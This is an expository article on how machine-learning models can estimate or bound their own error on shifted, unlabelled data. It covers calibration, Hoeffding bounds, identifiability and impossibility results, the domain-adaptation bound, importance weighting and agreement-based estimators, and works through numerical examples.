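# Models that estimate bounds on their own performance on new kinds of data

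## The problem: knowing how wrong a model will be on new data

Performance estimation under distribution shift means estimating how often a machine-learning model will be wrong on data unlike the data its developers trained and tested it on, usually before anyone has labelled the new data with correct answers. Developers normally measure a model's error on examples they held back from training, which estimates its error on more data of the same kind. When a hospital replaces its scanner, or a phone's owner walks into a noisy street, nobody knows whether that estimate still applies.

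The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed that a speech recogniser trained on clean speech does very poorly on noisy speech, yet often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. Some of them had seen this in systems they had trained. Much of the harm comes from the misplaced confidence. A medical classifier, they wrote, could give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection.

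Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) measured a modern version of this 2016 anecdote in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*. They gave Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, 400 sentences at 29 noise levels and counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that it got wrong with a confidence of at least 0.7. These made up 5.0% of all tokens in the mildest noise and 22.4% in the harshest. The word error rate began to climb steeply once the noise was louder than the speech, but confidence tracked accuracy reasonably well until the noise was about 5 to 10 decibels louder still. The 22.4% is a laboratory figure, since the noise was synthetic and the team removed obvious hallucinations before counting.

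### The request of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was a joint paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Olah (2016) announced it on 22 June 2016 in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and listed its five research problems, the last of which is robustness to distributional shift. The paper's seventh section describes this problem. Developers train a model on one distribution, for which they have plenty of labelled data, and deploy it on another, for which they have few or no labels. They want a model that often performs well on the second distribution and signals when it is performing badly, so that the system can act conservatively or ask a person.

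Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments on this problem. One was to train a state-of-the-art speech recogniser on a standard dataset, then get trustworthy confidence scores from it on noisy and accented speech, without harming its performance on the original data. The transcriptions of the new speech would not have to be good. A more general proposal was to build models that could "consistently estimate (bounds on) their performance on novel test distributions", using a single methodology for speech, sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is favourable) and computer vision. Covering all three is the demanding part, but a method that works on noisy audio alone may have succeeded because of something peculiar to noisy audio, and its users would learn little about how it would perform on other kinds of new data. The last proposal was to put a learning agent in an environment where it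 must interpret speech as part of a larger task and respond to its own estimates of its transcription error.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, calls for models that accurately assess their own domain of competence. It names trustworthy confidence on data unlike the training data as the greater challenge. The problem is still open. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes accuracy estimation on unlabelled, shifted data as "highly challenging" and existing approaches as relying mainly on empirical heuristics.

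### Source, target and the kinds of shift

The *source distribution* is the population that the labelled training and validation data come from. The *target distribution* is the new population on which people use the model, where they typically see only the inputs, such as recordings without transcripts or scans without diagnoses. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. A classifier's *error* on a distribution is the share of cases it gets wrong. For a classifier h, the target error is the probability that h(x) ≠ y when an input x and its correct label y come from the target distribution. *Accuracy* is one minus the error.

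Most of the theory addresses two kinds of shift, because each leaves something fixed that a method can use. Under *covariate shift* the inputs change, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), does not. For example, a hypothetical recogniser of spoken commands gets 6% of clean recordings wrong and 46% of noisy ones. If 5% of the source recordings are noisy, its source error is 8%. On a factory floor where 80% of recordings are noisy, its error rises to 38%, although the correct label for any given recording has not changed.

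Under *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) is motivated by medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. In an outbreak, more patients have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms as before. Suppose a diagnostic classifier misses 20% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. Its error is 8% when one patient in five is ill and 14% when three in five are. Both invented classifiers start with an error of 8%, and nobody could work out either one's error after the shift from that figure alone.

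### Confidence, average error and bounds

People often run together a model's confidence on one input, its average error over a distribution, and a bound on that average.

A model's *confidence* on a single input is the probability it assigns to its own answer. A model has good *calibration* on a distribution if these probabilities match how often it is right. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, it rains on 70% of the occasions when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. A model can be well calibrated without helping anyone find its mistakes. For example, a classifier that gave every answer 92% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on a source where its error rate is 8%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, therefore ranks calibration error below measures that do not reward a constant, uninformative score.

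A model's average confidence gives its average error on a distribution only if calibration holds on that same distribution, in which case average confidence equals accuracy. For example, if calibration holds on the target and the model's mean confidence over many unlabelled target recordings is 0.90, its target error is about 10%. This 10% is a *point estimate*, a single predicted value that may be above or below the true error. If the model is overconfident on the target, the estimate is too low by exactly the average overconfidence.

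Models are often overconfident on the target data. Later work regularly cites *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an early large benchmark of uncertainty methods under shift, for the finding that calibration degrades. Yet *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that most of the field long continued to test new calibration methods on data from the same distribution. Adjusting the model beforehand may not help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one number fitted on clean labelled data, on classifiers of satellite images. On images with cloud added, temperature scaling changed one model's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.400 to 0.403. The clean data held no information about cloud, so the fitted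 number could not correct for it.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), however, found that current-generation vision models move only slightly towards overconfidence under shift, much less than older ones. But a user with only unlabelled target data cannot tell directly whether their model has moved a little or a lot. Li and Kamnitsas (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, still name overly optimistic output probabilities as a main obstacle to estimating performance without labels.

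An *error bound* is a number that the target error does not exceed, with a stated probability and under stated assumptions. This is a stronger claim than an estimate. For example, the same classifier on the same data could have an estimated error of about 10% and an error bound of 15% that holds with 95% probability. The 2016 request covers both by putting "(bounds on)" in parentheses, but the difference is large for safety because only a bound includes a claim about the worst case.

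### The case without shift

When the source and target distributions are the same, a bound on a model's error is easy to get. Suppose a developer tests a finished classifier on 2,000 labelled examples that weren't used to build or choose it, and it gets 160 wrong, an observed error of 8%. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) explains how to use this result to bound the classifier's true error.

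Each test example is like the flip of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the true error. The developer does not know the bias but has seen 2,000 flips. If the true error were p, the chance of an observed error of q or less on m examples, for q below p, would be at most exp(−2m(p − q)²). This is Hoeffding's inequality. Now choose δ, the chance of failure that the developer will tolerate, set the expression equal to δ and solve for p. With probability at least 1 − δ,

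true error ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Dividing by 4,000 gives 0.00075, and the square root of that is 0.027. The bound is therefore 8% plus 2.7 points, or about 10.7%. The 95% means that over many repetitions with fresh test samples, the bound would fall below the true error at most one time in twenty. Langford recommends replacing Hoeffding's inequality with an exact binomial calculation, which lowers the bound here to about 9.1%.

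The argument holds for any classifier, such as a neural network or a lookup table. It requires only that the examples be drawn independently from the distribution in question. Langford calls this the one unverifiable assumption in his model.

When the classifier is used on a different target, the inequality still limits the source error, because the 160 mistakes were made on source data. The developer goes wrong by reading that limit as a limit on the target error. For the command recogniser on the factory floor, the true error is 38%, some 27 points above a bound that is still correct for the source. More source labels don't fix this. With 200,000 of them, the margin shrinks from 2.7 points to under 0.3, but the bound still applies only to the source error.

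With labelled examples from the target, we could apply the same formula there. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, point out that collecting them is prohibitively expensive and slow, especially when the target keeps changing. Unlabelled target inputs are plentiful by comparison, but they determine the error only under some assumption about the shift.

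### What a good bound has to do

A bound is *valid* on a given shift if the true target error does not exceed it. The *violation rate* is the share of shifts on which the error exceeds the bound. A method that produces 95% bounds should have a violation rate of no more than about 5% across many shifts. A bound of 100% error is always valid but *vacuous*, so a bound also needs *tightness*, which is how close a valid bound is to the true error.

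An error estimate that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong on a particular dataset. If a method puts the error 10 points too high on one hospital's scans and 10 points too low on another's, its average deviation is zero, but the second hospital is using a model that makes more errors than estimated. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that earlier methods were accurate on average over a wide collection of shifts but heavily underestimated the error on a sizeable fraction of them. The gap also grew with the true error, so the estimates were least reliable where users most needed them.

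Checking a violation rate takes many shifts, because each shift counts as a single trial, however many images it contains. If a method has no failures in m trials, Langford's formula bounds its true failure rate at ln(1/δ)/m, with confidence 1 − δ. A method with no violations on 20 benchmark shifts could therefore still have a true violation rate of up to 15%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 5% takes about 60 shifts without a violation. The calculation also assumes that the benchmark shifts and the shifts in deployment are independent draws from the same pool, which is the original problem again, with shifts in place of images. Rosenfeld and Garg similarly point out that anyone who relies on a method because it did well in experiments is implicitly assuming that whatever made it work will hold for future shifts too.

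A user should be able to check an estimator's assumptions, or at least judge whether they are plausible. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, say that how satisfied one should be with an estimator depends on how strong its assumptions are. Amodei and colleagues called the covariate shift assumption, that p(y|x) stays the same on the target data, both very strong and untestable, since it concerns target labels that nobody has seen. They warned that it could lead to silent failures. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) still describes it as the common assumption of performance estimation methods, and itself addresses the case where the population changes and faults appear in the data together.

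### Why a large estimate can be useful

It is sometimes possible to estimate a model's error even when the model cannot predict well. Suppose a classifier has to choose among ten equally common labels, and the new data are so unfamiliar that its answers are no better than chance. No adjustment can improve those answers without new information, but a method that estimates the error at about 90% is correct. Amodei and colleagues saw this as the attraction of *unsupervised risk estimation*, which means estimating a model's average loss on a new distribution from unlabelled inputs. Even if the new data look completely different from the training data, the method only has to return a high estimate of the loss.

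That number is useful because it changes what people do. If the operator of a transcription service learns that the error on a new group of callers is near 60%, they can send those calls to human typists, pay for labels, or adapt the model. An operator still relying on the old 8% figure does none of this. *Abstention*, declining to answer, can apply to one input or to the entire target distribution. A trustworthy average error is enough to decide whether to abstain on the entire distribution, even if nobody can tell which individual answers are wrong.

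A large upper bound on error is harder to interpret than a large estimate. A bound of 90% may mean that the classifier is failing, or only that the method could rule very little out, and the true error may be 12%. A cautious operator will hold the system back in both cases. In the second case, the operator loses the use of a working system. If this happens often enough, the operator will start to ignore the bound. Systems that can act have other options. Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent in a noisy room could move closer to the speaker.

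## Theory: why unlabelled data alone cannot reveal the error

Under distribution shift, collecting more data may not reduce uncertainty about an error rate, as it usually does. A developer might know the source distribution exactly, including its labels, and exactly how often each input occurs in the target. Garg and colleagues proved that even then, the developer cannot work out the target error of an arbitrary classifier without assuming something about how labels relate to inputs in the target.

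### Two errors from the same observations

A hypothetical classifier receives only two kinds of input, a and b, and predicts label 0 or label 1. In the source data, the two labels are equally common. Label 0 produces input a 90% of the time and label 1 produces it 30% of the time; the remaining inputs are b. The classifier predicts 0 for a and 1 for b, so it is wrong on 10% of the cases with label 0 and 30% of the cases with label 1. Its source error is therefore 20%.

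Input a makes up 60% of the source. In the target it makes up only 42%, and nobody has any target labels.

If this is a label shift, the rate of a within each label is unchanged, so the mix of labels must have changed. If q is the share of label 0 in the target, then 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.42, which gives q = 0.2. The target error is therefore 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%.

If the shift is a covariate shift, each input has each label as often as it did in the source. The classifier is wrong on 25% of the a inputs and 12.5% of the b inputs in the source, so its target error is 0.42 × 25% + 0.58 × 12.5% = 17.75%. The classifier has therefore become worse if the shift is a label shift and better if it is a covariate shift.

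| Share of all cases | a, label 0 | a, label 1 (mistake) | b, label 0 (mistake) | b, label 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 45% | 15% | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Target, if label shift | 18% | 24% | 2% | 56% | 26% |
| Target, if covariate shift | 31.5% | 10.5% | 7.25% | 50.75% | 17.75% |

In both target rows, a makes up 42% of the inputs and b makes up 58%, so unlabelled target data fits both rows equally well, however much the developer collects. Without either assumption, the target labels could be anything, and the error could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

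Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, a must make up between 30% and 90% of the inputs, so a target where a made up 20% would rule it out. Covariate shift is compatible with any share of a.

Garg and colleagues give a version of this example in which each label produces a bell curve of inputs. Their claim that the two assumptions lead to different errors for every classifier is too strong. Suppose label 0 produced input a 80% of the time and label 1 produced it 20% of the time. The classifier would then be wrong 20% of the time on each label and on each input, so both assumptions would give an error of 20% for any target. The same happens with two equally common bell curves and a boundary halfway between them. Their conclusion still holds, because a method meant for both kinds of shift fails if the two errors differ for even one classifier.

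### The identifiability result

Garg and colleagues showed that, with no restrictions on the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable exactly when the target's p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, is identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if only one value is consistent with the source distribution, the target inputs and whatever the developer assumes about the shift.

If only one p(y|x) is possible, anyone can calculate how often a given classifier will be wrong, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose two candidates, A and B, remain. Build a classifier that answers 0 wherever A makes label 1 more likely than B does, and answers 1 wherever A makes it less likely. This classifier has a higher error if A is true than if B is. The developer's observations are the same in both cases, so no calculation of the error based on them can be right in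 both. In the example, label 1 is more likely on both inputs under label shift than under covariate shift, so the classifier always answers 0. Its error is 80% under label shift and 61.25% under covariate shift.

Anyone who knew p(y|x) in the target distribution could build the best possible classifier for it by choosing the most likely label for each input. Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying accuracy is, in general, as hard as identifying the best classifier.

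The identifiability result covers methods that have to work for any classifier. An assumption about one particular classifier can determine its error on the target while leaving the labels unknown. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier example of a classifier that guesses among ten equally common labels. The error estimate of 90% is correct there, even though nobody can improve the predictions, because we know that the classifier's answers are unrelated to the correct labels.

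No single method can therefore estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to average thresholded confidence, the estimator they introduce in the same paper.

### The classical bound

An upper bound demands less than an exact error, so it might be possible with weaker assumptions. The standard bound comes from *domain adaptation*, the study of how to use labelled data from one distribution to make predictions on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, start with a class of classifiers H, such as all the classifiers that one neural network could become if its weights changed. Leaving aside the margins for finite samples, every classifier h in H satisfies

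target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(source, target) + λ.

The source error is what developers already measure. The other two terms need more explanation.

The term d is the *HΔH-divergence* ("H-delta-H"), which uses disagreements between classifiers in H to measure how differently the source and target inputs are distributed. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all such pairs. Calculating it requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues preferred it to the more obvious measure, the largest difference in probability over every possible set of inputs, because nobody can estimate that measure accurately from finite samples.

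The last term, λ, is the *joint error*, the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is small, at least one classifier in H does well on both distributions. This is often plausible. The paper's example is a spam filter trained on one group of users and applied to a new user, where people generally agree about what counts as spam.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier with the smallest joint error.

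1. When h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two classifiers disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus ½ d.
3. When h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement rate on the source is therefore at most the sum of their source errors.

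Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus ½ d, plus the two errors of h*, which make up λ.

Let H contain all four possible classifiers in the two-input example. The largest change in any disagreement rate is 18 percentage points, because the share of a falls from 60% to 42%. The table below adds a third possible target, in which every a has label 1 and every b has label 0, so the classifier is always wrong.

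| Target | True error | Source error | ½ d | λ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 17.75% | 20% | 18% | 37.75% | 75.75% |
| Label shift | 26% | 20% | 18% | 46% | 84% |
| Classifier always wrong | 100% | 20% | 18% | 80% | 118% |

The two measurable terms add up to 38% in every row, while the true error ranges from 17.75% to 100%. Only λ distinguishes the three targets, and it depends on target labels.

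In the rows for covariate shift and label shift, the classifier under test is the best common classifier. Its unknown target error is therefore part of λ, so a developer would already have to know that error to calculate the bound on it. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) make the general point that putting an upper bound on λ is equivalent to the original problem. Users of the classical bound normally assume that λ is small.

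Developers can also cause the assumption to fail. Some methods reweight the source data to look more like the target, which reduces the divergence. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, warns that this can increase λ by any amount. The developer would then see the measurable part of the bound improve but could not detect the increase in λ from the data.

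### Why the bound is usually vacuous for neural networks

Even if λ were zero, the classical bound would rarely be informative for a neural network. A network flexible enough to recognise speech can usually also learn to tell clean recordings from noisy ones. Suppose H contains a classifier that outputs 1 on every noisy recording and 0 on every clean one, and another that always outputs 0. The two never disagree on a clean source and always disagree on a noisy target. Half the divergence is then 100%, so the bound is at least 100%, even though the network may transcribe the noisy recordings well.

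The divergence is also hard to compute. In principle, a developer can train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and convert its error into a divergence, but finding the best such classifier is intractable for most useful classes. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that an approximation errs in the unsafe direction, by underestimating the divergence. The divergence is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, so any pair the developer finds gives only a lower bound on it. Putting this lower bound into the formula may produce a number below the true error.

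Finite samples add a margin, which in the version by Ben-David and colleagues is

4 √( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, δ is the chance of failure, and v is the *VC dimension* of H, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. For modern networks, v grows at least in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers, so one million is a modest value. With ten million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the margin is then about 730 percentage points. Getting it down to 10 points would take about 83 billion inputs.

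Other published bounds mostly share these problems. Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 bounds, including the classical one, and 22 contained a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, even if covariate shift holds and every target input can also occur in the source. None of the original papers had calculated its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson calculated four of them for neural networks on two image tasks, handwritten digits and X-rays, which they set up so that both conditions held. All four bounds were vacuous in their standard form. Some became tight with a technique that uses part of the training data to fix a reference network, so that the bound only has to account for how far further training moves the network away from that reference. This result is useful, but it still depends on both conditions.

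### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that no algorithm that learns a classifier from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs can avoid the two terms of the classical bound, the divergence and λ. If both are small, even a simple algorithm succeeds, as the classical bound implies. They asked whether covariate shift could replace either condition.

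Unlabelled data alone cannot reveal a model's error on the target distribution. Even if covariate shift holds and the divergence between source and target is arbitrarily small, there are source and target distributions on which, for every algorithm and sample size, some labelling of the target gives an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. The same is true if covariate shift holds and λ is small but the divergence is large.

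A simplified version of their construction shows how this can happen with a small divergence. The inputs are 2,000 numbered positions along a line. Source inputs fall only on odd positions and all have label 0, while target inputs fall only on even positions. Each classifier in H answers 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two classifiers disagree only between their cut-offs, where the numbers of odd and even positions differ by at most one, so their disagreement rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points from source to target. Covariate shift holds automatically because no position occurs in both distributions.

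The target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and the algorithm receives the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it outputs, the errors in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them the error is at least 50%.

The theorems are about learning a classifier, but the example also applies to estimating error. A classifier that always predicts 0 has a target error of 0% in one case and 100% in the other, yet an estimator would have to return the same number for both.

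This is consistent with Garg and colleagues' result that the error is identifiable under covariate shift, because they assume that every target input is also possible in the source and that both distributions are completely known. Suppose a source input falls on an even position once in a trillion draws. The labels at the even positions are then identifiable in principle, but no sample that anyone could collect would contain them. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that, even under very strong assumptions about the shift, the number of examples an algorithm needs grows without limit with the number of possible inputs. They also describe settings where most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are much cheaper than labelled ones.

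Ben-David and colleagues also studied reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. In one of their examples, given here with round numbers, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and are labelled 1, except those between 85 and 95, which are labelled 0. All the target inputs lie above 95. The best cut-off for the source is 85, which labels the entire target 0. Reweighting uses only the source examples above 95, so it labels the entire target 1. This cuts the target error from 100% to 0% if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0. A developer without target labels cannot tell which has happened, even though λ is at most 10% in either case. The second case breaks covariate shift as described here, but Ben-David and colleagues restore it by interleaving the source and target positions above 95.

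### Worst cases and ordinary shifts

These theorems establish that every method fails on some shift, but not how common such shifts are. Ben-David and colleagues themselves write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, for people and animals as well as for machines.

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic for two reasons. First, the HΔH-divergence covers every pair of classifiers in the class, but a user wants to know about only one classifier. Second, nobody chooses the true labels to make that classifier wrong. They remark that if somebody did, its accuracy on the target would be 0%, which hardly ever happens.

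They illustrate this with a straight line that separates circles from squares. The target shapes lie in a different region from the source shapes, so the divergence is at its maximum and the classical bound is vacuous. Some boundary fits the source and, if it were the true one, would make the line wrong on every target shape. But in their drawing, the simple boundaries that fit the source put the line's error at about 50% at most. Their critic-based bound assumes that the true labels are no worse for the classifier than those a simple critic can find.

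The argument is reasonable for a new hospital scanner, which was not designed to fool a classifier, but weaker for a spam filter, because spammers write their emails to get past it. Even for the scanner, the claim that ordinary shifts are mild has to be tested empirically, which takes labels from many targets. The theorems show that no method can estimate error from unlabelled data on every shift without assumptions, however good its benchmark results.

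### What the theorems leave open

A developer can make an assumption about the shift. In the two-input example, someone who knows that labels 0 and 1 are two diseases, and that a and b are the symptoms they cause, has good reason to assume label shift and report 26%. Ben-David and colleagues wanted assumptions that an expert in the field could judge, that mathematicians could state precisely, and that were strong enough for a guarantee. Their impression in 2010 was that very few assumptions in use met all three requirements.

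An algorithm can also refuse to answer when it cannot certify its performance. Stavropoulos studies such learners, but his guarantees still contain λ, as does the bound based on shift multiaccuracy, a new measure he proposes. The term remains because labels can change without any change in the inputs. If 60% of the target inputs were still a but every label had flipped, the unlabelled data would look exactly like the source data, and the learner would have no grounds for refusing.

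The remaining option is to obtain some target labels. Suppose the developer in the two-input example knows that the shift is either a label shift or a covariate shift. The developer could label target inputs at random and count the classifier's mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 880 labels are enough to tell an error of 26% from one of 17.75% with at most a 5% chance of choosing wrongly. If the developer labels only inputs equal to *a*, 58 labels are enough for the same 5% risk, because label 1 makes up 57% of these inputs under label shift and 25% under covariate shift.

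## Theory: bounds that hold if the shift is of a known kind

A developer who assumes something about the shift can often bound the target error without target labels. The assumption may be that part of the relationship between inputs and labels stays fixed, that several predictors make their mistakes independently, or that the target lies within a certain distance of the source. Each assumption leads to a formula, and the formulas fail in different ways when their assumptions are false.

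### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, a classifier's error changes only because some inputs become more common and others rarer. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by giving each labelled source example the weight

w(x) = probability of x in the target ÷ probability of x in the source.

To estimate the target error, the developer adds up the weights of the examples the classifier got wrong and divides by the total number of examples.

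In the earlier example of the spoken-command recogniser, noisy recordings make up 5% of the source data and 80% of the factory-floor data, so each noisy recording has a weight of 16 and each clean one a weight of about 0.21. In a typical sample of 2,000 source recordings, the recogniser makes 46 mistakes on the 100 noisy recordings and 114 on the 1,900 clean ones. The weighted mistakes add up to 46 × 16 + 114 × 0.21, or about 760. Dividing by 2,000 gives 38%, which is the true error on the factory floor, although the recogniser got only 8% of the sample wrong.

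This is a point estimate. Hoeffding's inequality turns it into a bound, but a single mistake can now count for as much as the largest weight, B, and the margin grows by the same factor:

target error ≤ weighted source error + B √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

With 2,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin without shift was 2.7 percentage points. If weights can reach 20, the margin grows to about 55 points. Reducing it to 2.7 again would take 400 times as many labels, or 800,000. On the factory floor, where B is 16, the margin is 44 points and the bound is 82%.

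Part of this looseness comes from the crude inequality, which allows for every example having the largest weight. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses rejection sampling instead, keeping each source example with probability w(x)/B and discarding the rest. The remaining examples are distributed like a labelled sample from the target, so the formula for the case without shift applies to them. On average, m/B examples remain. For the factory that is 125, of which 100 are noisy, and the bound falls to about 49%. With weights of up to 20, about 100 examples remain and the margin is 12 points instead of 55. The paper develops the method for sets of answers, but it also applies to single answers, which are sets of size one.

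The loss of data is unavoidable because few source examples resemble the target. Statisticians often summarise it as an *effective sample size*, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 2,000 recordings have an effective sample size of about 156. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) shows that a larger effective sample size gives a tighter bound.

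Under some shifts, the weights have no upper limit. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) points out that finite-sample bounds then require the average squared weight to be finite, which it often isn't in practice. Even when a bound exists, its margin shrinks more slowly as the number of labels, m, grows. According to *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023), the margin is proportional to m^(−3/8) with unbounded weights, compared with m^(−1/2) with bounded ones. Halving it therefore takes more than six times as many labels, rather than four times as many. If some target inputs never occur in the source, their weight is infinite and the method gives no bound.

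So far the weights have been known exactly, but a developer usually has to estimate them. A common way is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it gives an input probability p of coming from the target, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) did this with random forests, which average many decision trees. In about 2% of cases the forest was certain that an input came from the target, which made the weight infinite, so they limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Such a limit keeps the calculation stable but caps the weights at a value the developer chose. If the true weights are higher and the original classifier does badly on those inputs, the estimated error will be too low.

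Researchers can check the weights using unlabelled target data. The reweighted source inputs should look like the target inputs, and a target input unlike anything in the source is a warning. Researchers cannot test the covariate shift assumption this way, because that assumption concerns the target labels.

### Importance weighting under label shift

Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead of the input, and w(y) is the frequency of label y in the target divided by its frequency in the source. The target labels are unknown, but Lipton and colleagues showed how to recover these weights from the classifier's own predictions. Suppose C is the table of how often each combination of predicted and true label occurs in the source, and μ lists how often the classifier predicts each label on the target. Then μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ, the formula in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*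 (2020).

In the two-input example from the previous section, the classifier predicts label 0 on 42% of the target and label 1 on 58%. The equations are

0.45 w₀ + 0.15 w₁ = 0.42
0.05 w₀ + 0.35 w₁ = 0.58

and their solution is w₀ = 0.4 and w₁ = 1.6. The classifier's mistakes were 5% of the source with label 0 and 15% with label 1, so the target error is 5% × 0.4 + 15% × 1.6 = 26%, as before.

These weights are limited, because no label can make up more than 100% of the target. A label that makes up half of the source has a weight of at most 2. A disease that affects 5% of the source patients can have a weight as high as 20, which makes the margin 55 points again.

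Lipton and colleagues stress that the classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, provided that C is invertible. But it must respond differently to different labels. In the example, it predicts label 0 for 90% of the cases with label 0 and 30% of the cases with label 1. Because these rates are 60 points apart, a sampling error of one point in the predicted frequencies changes the estimated label mix by 1.7 points. If the rates were 52% and 48%, the same error would change the estimate by 25 points. A bound has to include this uncertainty as well as the usual margin for the source mistakes.

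Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift, as the two-input example showed. With these equations, a clearly negative weight is evidence against it, but a sensible solution doesn't confirm it. If the shift in the example were a covariate shift, the method would still report an error of 26% instead of the true 17.75%. Here the mistake happens to be on the safe side. Lipton and colleagues also offer a statistical test, which can detect a shift but can't establish that it is a label shift.

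### Predictors that make independent mistakes

Agreement between predictors can reveal how accurate they are if their mistakes are independent. Steinhardt and Liang trace the idea to Dawid and Skene, who used it in 1979 to estimate the error rates of observers. They credit a 2010 paper by Donmez and colleagues with formally posing the problem of estimating a model's risk without labels.

Suppose three classifiers answer the same yes-or-no question about each target input. Each is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is correct, and one classifier's mistakes tell us nothing about another's. Two classifiers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

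agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If we define c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a classifier that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one, the formula becomes c₁c₂ = 2 × agreement − 1.

Suppose the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of the inputs, the first and third on 70%, and the second and third on 65%. Then

c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.40, c₂c₃ = 0.30.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ = 0.8. Then c₂ = 0.6 and c₃ = 0.5, so the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 75%.

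Hoeffding's inequality can turn these estimates into bounds, since each agreement rate is an average over unlabelled inputs. If the rates come from 2,000 inputs, the error of the best classifier is at most 19% with 95% confidence. With 200,000 inputs the bound falls to 11%, close to the true 10%. Unlabelled inputs are often cheap enough to make this practical. The calculation uses no source data, so the target can differ from the source by any amount.

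The same agreement rates also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25%, because reversing every answer leaves the agreements unchanged. The developer has to assume that the classifiers are mostly better than chance. Steinhardt and Liang's method cannot detect exchanged labels either, so it reports an "optimistic risk", the lowest risk under any relabelling of the classes.

Shared mistakes are a more common danger. If the three classifiers are copies of one another, they agree on every input, so each product is 1 and the formula gives all of them an accuracy of 100%, even if they are wrong half the time. Milder dependence also distorts the estimates. Suppose three classifiers are each right 80% of the time, but all three make the same mistake on one input in ten, perhaps the noisiest, and their mistakes are independent on the rest. Each pair then agrees on about 82% of the inputs, and the formula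 puts each accuracy at 90%, so the estimated error is half the true error. Classifiers trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes like these, particularly on inputs that the data did not cover.

Steinhardt and Liang extended the idea from separate classifiers to parts of a single model. They assume that the input splits into three "views" that are independent given the label, and that the model's loss is a sum of terms that each depend on one view, plus a term that can be estimated without labels. With k classes, the number of unlabelled examples needed for a given precision grows roughly as k³ in practice and does not depend on the number of input features. More examples are needed when a class is rare or when the model responds to two classes in nearly the same way. The theorem covers losses such as the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and an extension covers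 sequences that follow a hidden Markov model.

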